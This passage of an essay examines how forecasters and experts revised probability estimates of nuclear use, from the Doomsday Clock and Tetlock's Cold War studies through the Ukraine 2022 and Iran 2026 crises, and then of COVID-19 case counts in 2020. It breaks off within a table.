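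Treaties and tests are definite events. The Soviet test of 1949, for example, ended the American monopoly on nuclear weapons and made possible a war in which both sides used them. The political climate is a looser category. In 1990 the magazine was responding to the collapse of Soviet-backed governments across Eastern Europe, which was strong evidence. In 1981 its reasons ranged from the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan to President Ronald Reagan's "hawkish posturing". The 2012 explanation mentions the rhetoric of North Korea's leader, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) blames leaders for both rhetoric and policies that make the dangers worse.

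The hands of the Doomsday Clock did not move during the Cuban Missile Crisis. In a note reposted by Middle East Transparent, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* explained that too little was known at the time about the standoff or how it would end. Printing was also slow. Wargowski (2022), in *Deja Vu and Nuclear Roulette*, describes an editorial that the guest writer Harrison Brown began on 24 October 1962, at the height of the crisis, but the magazine's first editorials about the crisis did not appear until December. The Clock next moved in 1963, from seven minutes before midnight to twelve minutes before.

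The Doomsday Clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous weeks of the Cold War, and was then moved away from midnight. This may be consistent, because the crisis suggested that the risk had been higher than people realised, while the test ban and a new direct line between Washington and Moscow were reasons to expect less risk in future. But anyone using the Clock to follow the danger week by week would have missed the crisis.

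Defenders of the Doomsday Clock reply that it was never meant as a forecast. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls it a metaphor and a warning to the public. A scientist involved with the Clock told The New Republic, in *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*, that the number was "frankly arbitrary" and that the purpose was to motivate people. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* concluded that the Clock measures how worried the board is.

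This answers the complaint that nobody has defined what a minute means, but it doesn't cover everything the board says. In 2020 the board stated that the world was more dangerous than ever before, even at the height of the Cold War, which is a comparison of risks that could be false. The comparison also covers more than nuclear weapons, because the board has counted climate change since 2007 and now considers biotechnology and AI. A move towards midnight may therefore reflect no change in nuclear danger.

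### How Soviet specialists explained Gorbachev

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research later led to the superforecaster tournaments, became interested in forecasting while serving on a committee on preventing nuclear war in the mid-1980s. He recalls in *Superforecasting* (2015) that liberal specialists on the Soviet Union feared Reagan's hard line was strengthening hardliners in the Kremlin and bringing war closer. Conservative specialists thought the Soviet system would keep producing the same kind of leader and little would change. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and soon began reforms neither camp had expected.

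Both camps quickly found explanations. Liberals said that the failing Soviet economy had forced the reforms, and that Reagan had if anything delayed them. Conservatives said that Reagan's military spending had forced Moscow to give way. Each explanation may be partly right, but each allowed its proponents to keep their beliefs after a failed forecast.

Tetlock then tested for this by asking experts in advance how likely an outcome would be if their own view of a country was correct, and how likely if a rival view was correct. The two answers give a likelihood ratio, which determines how much the expert should update once the outcome is known. Experts whose forecasts came true became more confident in their views by roughly the right amount, but many of those whose forecasts failed barely changed their minds.

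In a 1998 article subtitled "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right", he described how they defended themselves. Some said a condition of the forecast had not been met, or an outside shock had intervened. Others said they were wrong only about the timing. Specialists who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power could point to the coup attempt of August 1991 and argue that it had nearly succeeded. Some said overestimating the Soviet threat had been the right mistake to make, and others said politics is too unpredictable for one failure to count.

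Any of these excuses can be true. But the experts showed their bias by using them much more when they had been wrong than when they had been right, although a correct forecast can also be due to luck. The excuse about timing is particularly convenient for catastrophe forecasts, since a war that has not happened yet can always happen later.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Tetlock also asked specialists for much longer-range forecasts, which he could check only in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In both years respondents estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast 40 possible changes to national borders.

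The results for 25 years are below. The Brier scores here run from 0 to 1, half the range used earlier, and lower is better. The benchmark gives every case the same probability, the rate at which such changes actually happened.

| 25-year forecasts | Specialists | Non-specialists | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability for those that went nuclear | 72% | 52% | 12% |
| Average probability for those that did not | 9% | 13% | 12% |
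| Brier score, nuclear weapons | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Average probability for borders that changed | 37% | 41% | 23% |
| Average probability for borders that did not | 14% | 14% | 23% |
| Brier score, borders | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The proliferation specialists were good at distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested bombs the next year, and North Korea followed in 2006. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear by a given date, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for everyone else. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage.

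The specialists' record looks better than the Lugar survey's. Their 25-year probabilities across the 42 nuclear questions add up to about seven new nuclear powers, and there were five, counting Pakistan and North Korea twice because they were on both lists. Lugar's median respondent expected four in ten years, and there was one at most. Considering countries one at a time may have helped the specialists, since a forecaster who expects four newcomers then has to name them. Or the mood after 2001 may have raised the Lugar estimates, but the two groups differed in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

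The 34 people questioned in 1997 also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. For the next hundred years the two groups nearly agreed, at 40% and 42%. The specialists' figures all imply a risk of roughly 0.5% to 0.7% a year.

No such use followed, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this success is fragile, because if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. The study has other weaknesses. Respondents spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of the answers on proliferation and borders were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also didn't ask the same people again as the years passed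 without nuclear use, so the study measures how well people predicted but not how they updated their forecasts.

### What 76 quiet years should do to a forecast

If the risk of nuclear use is the same every year, it is easy to calculate how surprising the quiet is:

| Risk per year | Chance of 76 years without nuclear use |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 68% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 2% | 22% |
| 5% | 2% |

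The decades without nuclear use are strong evidence against a constant risk of 5% a year. They are weak evidence for a risk of 0.1% over one of 1%, because such a long period without use is only twice as likely at 0.1%.

How far an estimate should fall depends on where the forecaster began. Suppose that in 1945 someone thought yearly risks of 0.1%, 1% and 5% equally plausible, for an average of 2%. Multiplying each possibility by the chance of the quiet that followed, and rescaling so that the three add up to 100%, gives a new average:

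| Years without use | Estimated risk for the next year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.03% |
| 20 | 1.26% |
| 40 | 0.80% |
| 60 | 0.57% |
| 76 | 0.47% |

The estimate falls by more than three-quarters, mostly in the early years. A 77th year without nuclear use would lower it only from 0.467% to 0.462%. A forecaster who gave the same yearly risk in 2021 as in 2020 was therefore not ignoring evidence, but one who had kept the same figure since 1950 probably was, unless something else had raised the risk.

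Estimating the risk of nuclear use from the decades without it assumes that the risk has stayed constant, but the number of nuclear-armed states and the relations between them have changed greatly since 1945. Decades without nuclear war between Washington and Moscow are poor evidence about India and Pakistan, which have faced each other as declared nuclear powers only since 1998.

### Near misses and survivors

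Counting years also treats 1962 like any other year without a war. The engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares each year to a coin toss and argues that we should notice when the coin teeters on its edge before falling the right way. His example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner. It had no fatal crash until July 2000, but the danger could be seen earlier in its tyre failures, which were ten to a hundred times as frequent as those of ordinary airliners. More than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank. That July a burst tyre ruptured a tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire and brought an aircraft down.

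Hellman applies the same reasoning to nuclear crises and puts the risk of a major nuclear war at around 1% a year. At that rate, a child born today would have a better than even chance of seeing one in their lifetime.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to judge how close each incident came to nuclear war. If the Cuban crisis had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war, it alone contributed an average risk of 0.44% a year over the 76 years. With Bundy's estimate of one in 100, it contributed 0.013%. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war but does not rate them, because experts disagree so sharply. Some think many of the incidents came close, and at least one thinks none has since 1945. The submarine story is also disputed, and according to other accounts the crew never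 came close to firing.

If each of 60 incidents had carried an independent 5% chance of war, the world would have avoided war only about one time in 20. At 1% each, it would have done so about 55% of the time. A long list of near misses is therefore evidence that dangerous situations are common and that most of them were unlikely to lead to war.

People seem to interpret the list according to what they already believe about deterrence. Among the 34 forecasters of 1997, those who thought nuclear deterrence fragile also counted more close calls in the Cold War (a correlation of 0.79) and gave higher probabilities of nuclear war over the next century. The close calls may have persuaded them that deterrence was fragile, or that belief may have led them to count ambiguous incidents as close calls.

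The other objection is that only survivors make forecasts. A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave no forecasters, so any forecaster who looks back will find that no such war has happened. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect an "anthropic shadow".

How much survivorship bias matters here depends on how many people a nuclear war would leave alive. If 1,000 copies of the world each had a 5% yearly risk of war, after 76 years about 20 would have had no war and 980 would have had one. If forecasters survive every war, 2% of the worlds that still contain forecasters have had no war. If half of the wars leave no forecasters, the figure rises to about 4%, and the absence of war is still strong evidence against such a high risk. The figure would reach 67% only if 99 wars in 100 left no forecasters, and the absence of war would then be very weak evidence.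 Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to correct for the bias. If it is, the correction hardly affects forecasts of a single nuclear detonation, which nearly everyone would survive, but it means that the absence of war is almost no evidence about the risk of human extinction.

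## Nuclear forecasts under threat: Ukraine from 2022 and Iran in 2026

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the danger of nuclear use could plausibly change from one week to the next, and several groups published probabilities during the crisis. Their forecasts were much higher in early October than in March, and some had halved by the end of October. The reasons for these changes are hard to establish because the groups asked about different events over different periods.

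### The forecasts of 2022

In early March 2022, Samotsvety (2022) asked eight forecasters, some from outside the group, how likely a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia was to kill at least one person within a month. Their combined forecast was 0.067%. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (Metaculus, 2022) reports forecasts from 13 experienced forecasters with strong records, recruited by Metaculus. On 24 March, their median forecasts were 1% or less for a nuclear detonation in Ukraine before 2023, 2% for a Russian nuclear weapon killing anyone outside Russia, and 11% for any Russian detonation, including a test.

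Other people were already more worried. The superforecaster Robert de Neufville gave a 4% chance in March that nuclear use would kill someone by 1 July, according to Brookings. J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist who published a critique of Samotsvety's forecast, put the chance of a conventional war between NATO and Russia within a year at 5%, and the chance that such a war would turn nuclear at 25%. Together these come to about 0.10% a month, close to Samotsvety's figure. But he put the chance that a nuclear exchange would reach London at 65%, against Samotsvety's 18%, so his overall risk to the city was more than five times as high. The two sides had seen the same news but disagreed about whether governments could stop a nuclear war once it had started.

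In October Samotsvety asked a new question, whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The Swift Centre, whose panel includes superforecasters and finance professionals, asked about a hostile detonation anywhere in Europe and published the results in UnHerd (2022). It repeated the question about three weeks later in *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon*. A larger crowd answered the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will Russia test or use a nuclear weapon in the next month?* (2022).

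| When in 2022 | Battlefield | Official acts and speeches | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | The Russian invasion falters | Putin has put his nuclear forces on alert; Biden has ruled out sending troops | Samotsvety: 0.067% for a NATO–Russia nuclear exchange within a month. Metaculus professionals: 1% or less for a detonation in Ukraine before 2023 |
| 21 September to 4 October | Ukraine advances and retakes Lyman | Russia calls up reservists and annexes four regions; Putin and Medvedev make nuclear threats | Samotsvety: 5.3% for Russian use in Ukraine within a month, 16% within a year. Metaculus public crowd: 7% for a detonation in Ukraine before 2023 |
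| 6 to 17 October | Ukraine attacks the Kerch Bridge to Crimea; Russia fires missiles at Ukrainian cities | Biden speaks of "Armageddon" | Swift Centre panel in UnHerd: 9% for a hostile detonation in Europe before 30 April 2023 |
| Late October | Ukrainian forces close in on Kherson; Russia bombards the power grid | Russia accuses Ukraine of planning a dirty bomb attack and holds nuclear exercises; Putin sees "no point" in using nuclear weapons in Ukraine | Swift Centre: 4% for the same event and deadline |
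| November and early December | Russia abandons Kherson | The Kremlin plays down the nuclear risk | RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd: 8% for a test or use in the period ending 6 November, 4% in the period ending 6 December |

The RAND question includes tests, which may account for much of its probability. In March the Metaculus professionals had thought a Russian detonation of any kind was at least 11 times as likely as one in Ukraine. The exact RAND figure for the first period was 7.71%, based on 182 forecasts from 129 forecasters, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Most forecasters therefore answered only once, so the end-of-period figure partly reflects what people thought at the beginning.

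Samotsvety first published a probability of 8.6% for nuclear weapons use in Ukraine within a month, and 23% within a year. After a reader checked the arithmetic, the group found that it had left out one forecaster's answer. The correction lowered the monthly figure by 3.3 percentage points in a day. That was more than half the size of the drop in the Swift Centre's forecast over three weeks of war.

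### The rise in early autumn

The *Forecasting Newsletter for October 2022* (2022) reported that estimates of nuclear risk had "spiked" and frightened Elon Musk. The size of the spike depends on the question. Metaculus asked professional forecasters in March, and the public on its site, an identically worded question about a nuclear detonation in Ukraine before 2023. The professionals gave 1% or less with nine months to go, and the public crowd gave 7% in early October with three months to go. As a constant monthly risk, that is a rise from at most 0.1% to about 2.4%. If forecasters are rational, at most one in seven forecasts that start at 1% should ever reach 7%. However, the two groups had different members, so some of the gap may already have existed in March.

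Samotsvety's comparable figures rose much less. Its October answers implied a 0.13% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine and that nuclear conflict would then spread beyond Ukraine, each step within a month. That is about double the March figure for a NATO–Russia exchange. The much higher 5.3% figure was for use in Ukraine, and Samotsvety had no March forecast of that to compare it with.

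One member, Nuño Sempere, wrote in a footnote to the Samotsvety post that the size of the group's update suggested that the March forecast hadn't properly accounted for future changes. He was responding to the uncorrected numbers, in which the risk to London rose about fivefold. A rational forecast has up to a one-in-five chance of rising fivefold, so one such rise is weak evidence that the earlier forecast was flawed. Sempere also acknowledged that events might have followed one of the worst 10% to 20% of scenarios. Other members noted that the March forecast had covered only a month.

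It is harder to tell what caused the rise. Earlier in the year, the Swift Centre's panel had given little weight to threats alone. In June Lithuania restricted Russian exports to Kaliningrad, and Russia threatened to seize the land between Kaliningrad and the rest of Russia. A July article in UnHerd (2022) reported that the forecasters considered most such talk "chest-thumping without action". They gave an 8% chance that Russian forces would be involved in 25 or more deaths on NATO territory by the end of 2023, and they mostly had accidents in mind. This was a reasonable reading of Russia's record. Horovitz and Arndt (2022) studied Russia's statements and actions in the first seven months of the war in *Russia’s Catch-all Nuclear Rhetoric in Its War against Ukraine* and found that Moscow had been careful.

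By October, Russia was suffering military defeats as well as making threats. To try to measure how much the defeats mattered, the Swift Centre asked its forecasters how likely a nuclear detonation would be in the 30 days after various Ukrainian victories. For comparison, its 9% forecast implied a 1.3% risk in an ordinary 30-day period.

| Ukrainian victory | Chance of it before 1 April 2023 | Chance of a hostile detonation in the next 30 days |
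|---|---|---|
| Takes Sievierodonetsk, just behind Russian lines | 71% | 3.3% |
| Takes Melitopol, in the south-east | 48% | 5.1% |
| Takes Chaplynka, near Crimea | 44% | 5.5% |
| Takes all of Kherson and Zaporizhia provinces | 31% | 3.2% |
| Takes Mariupol, deep behind Russian lines | 21% | 1.6% |
| Takes all of Donetsk and Luhansk provinces | 18% | 1.2% |

The forecasters put the risk highest if Russia lost towns that opened the way to Crimea, and no higher than usual if it lost the whole east. If they had merely associated bad news for Russia with nuclear danger, they would have given the highest numbers for the worst defeats. Several reasoned that Russia would use a nuclear weapon, if at all, before the war was lost. The answers also show that the panel's nuclear forecast depended partly on its military forecast. The panel expected Ukraine to keep advancing, but Ukraine achieved none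 of the six victories by April 2023. Some of the 9% may therefore have come from overconfidence in the Ukrainian army rather than from Putin's speeches.

Samotsvety's forecasters cited both rhetoric and evidence. One pointed to Putin's promise to use everything he had to protect the annexed regions. Another thought the Ukrainians were calling his bluff and that he had few good options left. A third didn't want to repeat the mistake superforecasters had made when they underestimated the chance of the invasion because they relied on certain base rates and misjudged Putin's willingness to take risks. That lesson could make a forecaster respond more strongly to a threat in October than to an identical one in January, before the invasion had shown that Putin would take enormous risks.

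### The fall in late October

The Swift Centre's forecast fell from 9% to about 4% in three weeks. Because the deadline was fixed, the passage of time alone should have lowered the forecast to about 8%. The rest of the fall implies that the forecasters had seen evidence that was about twice as likely to appear if no attack was coming as if one was.

The forecasters saw plenty of alarming news in those weeks. Russia made its dirty bomb accusations, and its state television showed Putin overseeing nuclear exercises. Ukrainian forces were closing in on Kherson, although Russian troops there could still retreat across the Dnipro. If the forecasters had followed the volume of threats, or the attention they received, their forecast should have risen.

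The forecasters said they had lowered their estimate because Russia was showing a commitment to conventional fighting. One pointed to the mobilisation of hundreds of thousands of men and the wave of strikes on the power grid, and asked whether this looked like a leader who thought he had run out of conventional options. The strikes were new evidence, but Putin had announced the mobilisation on 21 September, before the panel gave its first forecast. Several forecasters also thought that Putin's subordinates might refuse to carry out a nuclear order, which was equally true three weeks earlier. So part of the fall looks like a correction of a forecast that had been too high.

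Putin's remark that there was "no point" in a nuclear strike may also have helped. He gains from alarm, so his reassurances are better evidence than his threats.

Other forecasts also fell. On 19 October Samotsvety added a note that its estimates were out of date, and Sempere reported that forecasters he had since consulted gave lower ones. This evidence is not fully independent of the Swift Centre's forecasts, because about two people belonged to both groups. The RAND crowd's figure halved from 8% to 4% over the period in which Russia left Kherson, then rose to 6% for the final period, which ended on 1 February. That rise may not be real, because the final period was almost twice as long. If forecasters took the question to cover all of it, 6% is only about 3% a month.

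The Metaculus crowd ended at a median of 1% on *Will at least one nuclear weapon be detonated in Ukraine before 2023?*, and the final forecast on Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 April 2023, will Russia detonate a nuclear device* (2022) was 0.49%. These numbers are less informative than they look, because both forecasts would have fallen almost to zero as their deadlines arrived, whatever the forecasters thought of Putin.

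These forecasts were all recorded weeks apart, so they can't show whether forecasters raised their estimates on the day of the annexation or only after a weekend of frightening headlines.

### The tournament that ended in October

The XPT, the tournament on existential risks, ran from June to 31 October 2022, which covered the whole scare. The medians that the Forecasting Research Institute published are from the tournament's final stage, so they don't show whether nuclear forecasts rose that autumn. Comparing them with earlier medians might not settle whether the scare had an effect, because participants spent the same months reading each other's forecasts and trying to change each other's minds.

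The final answers do reflect the crisis slightly. The median superforecaster gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by the end of 2024, and 4% by the end of 2030. Those figures imply an annual risk of about 0.7% until the end of 2024 and 0.4% afterwards. In their written arguments, some participants said the war in Ukraine and tension between the United States and China had made the next two years unusually dangerous, while others accused them of recency bias, or giving too much weight to the latest events. Only 37 superforecasters and four nuclear specialists answered this question.

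The superforecasters' 1.5% by the end of 2024 and the Swift Centre's 4% by the following April could both be right, because the Swift Centre's question counted any hostile detonation, even one that killed nobody. The forecasts are consistent if fewer than four in ten such attacks would kill more than 1,000 people, which is plausible for a warning shot over the Black Sea or a small weapon aimed at troops.

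### The secret estimate for Kherson

Outside forecasters did not have the reported US intelligence estimate of a 50% chance of nuclear use if Ukrainian forces encircled the Russian troops in Kherson. Biden made his "Armageddon" remark after a briefing on that estimate, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so it would have been wrong to dismiss the remark as mere rhetoric.

Still, the public heard the alarming word without the condition attached to it. If an encirclement had a 10% chance, the Kherson scenario added five percentage points to the overall risk, and if it had a 30% chance, the scenario added 15. Anyone who heard that the president feared nuclear war and took 50% as the overall forecast would have badly overestimated the risk.

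Other well-informed people sounded calmer. On 7 October Nikolai Sokov, a disarmament specialist in Vienna, called the probability of nuclear use against Ukraine "very, very low" (Camba 2022, *Ukraine war*). Ukrinform's *Risk of Russian nuclear attack against Ukraine low* quotes a similar judgement on 18 October from Jens Stoltenberg, then head of NATO, who also received secret briefings. Stoltenberg had a reason to reassure the public, and Biden to warn Moscow, so neither statement reflected the evidence alone.

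A former senior US official told a forecaster in the Samotsvety group that there was a 20% chance Russia would use nuclear weapons by the end of the year. The forecaster thought this was too high at the time, but by October considered it reasonable and regretted not giving it more weight.

The Swift Centre's panel estimated that if Russia lost all of Kherson and Zaporizhia provinces, there would be a 3.2% chance of a nuclear detonation within the following month. This is compatible with the intelligence estimate because losing territory is different from having an army trapped, and some of the panel thought the moment for nuclear use would have passed by the time both provinces fell. Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November before Ukraine could encircle its troops, so the 50% estimate was never tested.

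The published forecasts also cannot show how much Biden's remark changed anyone's estimate. The RAND question opened on 6 October, the day he made it, and the Swift Centre collected its first forecasts within days, so neither had an earlier forecast for comparison.

### The dispute over the estimates

Nelson and Montgomery wrote the Brookings critique in October, when the estimates were near their peak. They objected to published figures of 10% to 20%, 20% to 25% and 16.8%, the last of which they considered absurdly precise. They argued that even teams of superforecasters depend on good base rates, which don't exist for nuclear war. They also argued that public threats are visible while efforts to calm a crisis are often secret, so forecasters see only one side of the evidence and their estimates keep rising. They recommended replacing probabilities with relative statements such as "more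 than yesterday".

The ratchet did not work as they predicted. The Swift Centre's forecast halved during some of the noisiest weeks of the war. Their argument about hidden evidence is still sound, but the Kherson assessment shows that governments can also hide reasons for alarm. A forecaster who knows that governments usually work in private to prevent disaster can allow for this from the start, although nobody knows how much to allow.

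Samotsvety's forecasters admitted the problem with base rates. One described a rule of thumb from another forecasting site, never to go below 5% when the outcome depends on one person's decision, because outsiders can't see that person's reasons. The rule is a sensible guard against overconfidence, but it can't work for a question that forecasters answer every month, because a 5% monthly risk compounds to 46% over a year. It also stops forecasters from going below 5% however reassuring the evidence is.

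A reader of Samotsvety's post found a different weakness, which was that the forecasts were inconsistent. The group's estimates for each step towards a strike on London multiplied to 0.019%, but its direct estimate for a strike in October was 0.066%. Four of the seven forecasters failed at least two of the reader's three consistency tests. A member of the group replied that some of these problems resulted from working quickly, like an emergency response team. Since the two methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of three, a doubling between March and October is weak evidence that anyone's opinion of the danger had changed.

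The best answer to the critique came from James Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear programme. In March 2022 he had publicly doubted that anyone could usefully estimate the likelihood of nuclear use. A year later he still thought it was very difficult, but he had concluded that governments can't avoid making such estimates. Someone can reasonably support arming Ukraine for an attack on Crimea if they see a 0.01% chance that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons, but might not if they see a 10% chance, so knowing only that the risk has risen doesn't help them decide.

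Acton also recommended forecasting specific scenarios instead of nuclear war in general. He thought if the war turned nuclear, it would very probably be because Ukraine had tried to retake Crimea. Before the invasion, he would have named a NATO intervention as the main risk. Forecasters who had kept that earlier scenario in mind could have followed the news closely but still watched for the wrong events.

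### Experts and invented crises

In 2024 Acton and two colleagues tested this approach in three workshops for the Carnegie Endowment, on US crises with North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, country specialists and skilled forecasters. For each pair of countries, they read four invented scenarios set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. They then estimated the chance that the crisis would escalate from one threshold to the next: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state.

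The participants discussed each step but kept their numbers private. Their estimates differed enormously. In one scenario involving China, one participant's answers implied about a one in 11 chance of a nuclear attack on a US state. Another's implied a chance so small that, if the crisis happened once a second, an observer would typically wait more than 2,000 times the age of the universe to see an attack.

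Some of the spread comes from multiplying probabilities. A participant who gives each of five steps a 10% chance arrives at one in 100,000, while one who gives each step 1% arrives at one in 10 billion. Headlines can't explain the differences, because everyone had read the same page about an imaginary crisis. Expertise doesn't explain them either, since specialists and forecasters gave similarly scattered answers. The spread was so wide that the researchers couldn't tell whether the group considered any kind of crisis more dangerous than another.

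Participants also disagreed about how disaster would come about, though each tended to be confident in their own view. On average, they thought an all-out nuclear war would follow their single most likely path 70% to 75% of the time, but the group named five to eight different paths for every scenario. One participant was almost certain that North Korea would attack a US state directly, without any of the intermediate steps, while another was certain that it would go through all of them.

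Forecasters who disagree about how a nuclear war would start can respond differently to the same news and both be following the evidence as they understand it. If North Korea put its nuclear forces on alert, the second participant should raise their forecast sharply, because they consider an alert a necessary step towards war. The first could leave theirs almost unchanged, because they think an alert almost never comes before the kind of attack they fear.

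### Forecasts to 2045

The survey by Williams and colleagues, published the same year, covered a much longer period. The median superforecaster put the probability of more than 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045 at 1%, and the median nuclear expert put it at 5%. Those are annual risks of about 0.05% and 0.24%.

The superforecasters' 1% forecast in 2024 is lower than expected from the XPT. In October 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, or about 0.07% a year. The 2024 forecast should have been higher because it covered any nuclear catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people. Superforecasters may have become less worried as the crisis passed. But the surveys did not follow a matched panel, and with numbers this small a few different respondents could account for the gap. The experts' forecasts are in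 the expected order, with an annual risk of 0.12% for the larger catastrophe in 2022 and 0.24% for the smaller one in 2024.

The experts said an Iranian nuclear weapon, unlike a North Korean test, would change their forecasts, but it would raise their median only from 5% to about 7.5%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. That is a modest change for an event that would attract so much attention. In 2022, by contrast, forecasts changed by factors of two or more within weeks. A 20-year forecast should be steadier than a six-month one, because a crisis that ends peacefully takes up only a small part of the period.

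### What the Iran war should change

In Ukraine, forecasters worried that a nuclear power would use its weapons to avoid defeat. That worry applied less to the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and neither the United States nor Israel risked losing its army or territory to Iran. A presidential threat to destroy Iranian targets could therefore be strong evidence of more bombing but weak evidence of nuclear use. A forecaster who raised both probabilities by the same factor would be reacting to how violent the threat sounded.

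The war could change long-range forecasts mainly by changing the chance that Iran builds a bomb. Suppose an expert with the survey's median views gave Iran a 40% chance of getting one by 2045. The expert's 5% forecast is then a weighted average of 7.5% with an Iranian bomb and 3.3% without one. If air strikes cut the chance of a bomb to 20%, the forecast should fall to 4.2%. If the strikes instead convinced Iran's leaders that only a bomb could protect them, and the chance rose to 60%, the forecast should rise to 5.8%. Either way, a war that dominated the news for months would change the forecast by less than one percentage point.

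Ceasefires should have a larger effect on short-range forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance of nuclear use within 90 days, and a ceasefire begins after 30. With 60 days left, the passage of time alone should lower the forecast to about 1.3%. A fall to 0.3% would mean that the forecaster considered a ceasefire about 4.5 times as likely if no nuclear attack was coming as if one was. If the ceasefire then collapsed, the forecast should regain most of that reduction, and this rise would also be a response to evidence. A researcher would need forecasters' answers to one fixed question immediately before and after each threat, strike and ceasefire to tell whether they behaved this way in 2026.

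## Pandemic forecasts as case counts rise

Forecasters in an epidemic get new case counts every day and learn within a week whether their forecasts for that week were right, whereas nuclear forecasters in 2022 had to guess at Putin's intentions. In early 2020, most COVID-19 forecasters revised their forecasts in the right direction as the counts came in, but too slowly.

### Why slow updating costs more in an epidemic

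An epidemic grows exponentially when each infected person passes the virus to more than one other person on average. Cases then multiply by about the same factor each week. If 1,000 cases double every three days, there will be about a million after 30 days. A forecaster who thinks they double every four days will expect about 181,000.

Revising a forecast too little does less harm when the right answer doesn't change. Suppose a forecast is 16 times too low, and each week the forecaster corrects half the error on a logarithmic scale. The forecast is four times too low after one week, two times too low after two, and 1.4 times too low after three. But if the right answer quadruples every week, the forecaster never catches up. A forecast that is four times too low becomes 16 times too low by the following week, and correcting half the error only makes it four times too low again.

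Early case counts in an epidemic look harmless. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) describes people who said there was no reason to panic because the United States had only ten cases, and compares this to dismissing an asteroid because it is several weeks away. The growth rate was much better evidence of the danger than the total number of cases.

### The weekly surveys of disease modellers

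The best record of experts updating their forecasts during a catastrophe comes from 13 weekly surveys that began on 18 February 2020. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes these surveys of researchers who build or interpret models of infectious disease. Of the 72 people invited, 41 took part, and about 19 answered in a typical week. The surveys contained 73 questions about the US outbreak, and McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probabilities with equal weights.

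McAndrew's *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19* reproduces one of the first questions, which was whether the United States would have more than 100 confirmed cases on 1 April. The country had 139,061 by 29 March.

Each week the experts also forecast how many cases the country would have reported by Sunday. In the first four surveys, their median forecast was 51% too low on average. If a count quadruples in a week, a forecaster who predicted half of the new total expected it only to double.

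In the other nine surveys, the average error was just 2.5%, but only because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that in the fifth survey the experts gave an 80% chance that the count on 22 March would be between 7,061 and 24,180. It was 33,404. Their median must therefore have been at least 28% too low, which means the medians in the other eight surveys were at least 6% too high on average. The fifth survey also asked about 29 March, when the true count was higher than 15 of the 18 experts had thought possible.

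McAndrew and Reich report that accuracy improved after they began sending participants weekly feedback on 9 March. The feedback may have helped, but the epidemic was also becoming easier to forecast. The table uses the counts that researchers and Metaculus used to score forecasts:

| Period in 2020 | Reported US cases | Doubling time | Error from being a week behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 29 March | 33,404 to 139,061 | 3.4 days | 4.2 times too low |
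| 29 March to 20 April | 139,061 to 751,062 | 9 days | 1.7 times too low |
| 20 April to 3 May | 751,062 to 1,152,006 | 21 days | 1.3 times too low |

A panel that stayed exactly one week out of date would have appeared to become much more accurate without learning anything.

The experts' forecasts of total deaths were steadier. In five surveys between 16 March and 4 May, their median forecast for US deaths by the end of 2020 stayed between 150,000 and a little over 250,000. The country had recorded fewer than 100 deaths at the time of the first survey, but the experts already expected the toll to climb, so most of the later rise was not new evidence. The final count was 336,802, higher than their medians but within the range they gave in each survey. On 30 March they gave a 46% chance of more than 250,000 deaths, when a model used by the federal government was predicting 81,000.

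Because the experts followed the data closely, its faults also affected their estimates. Their median estimates of the share of infections detected in official counts ranged from 6% to 16%. Some later models put the share in early March as low as 0.1%. The computer models available at the time were wrong in much the same way as the experts.

### British experts and the public

In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, modellers and clinicians, and 2,086 members of the public. Everyone made four forecasts about the end of the year and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. About three-quarters of the ranges should therefore have contained the outcome, but far fewer did:

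| Forecast | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts whose range contained it | Public whose range contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
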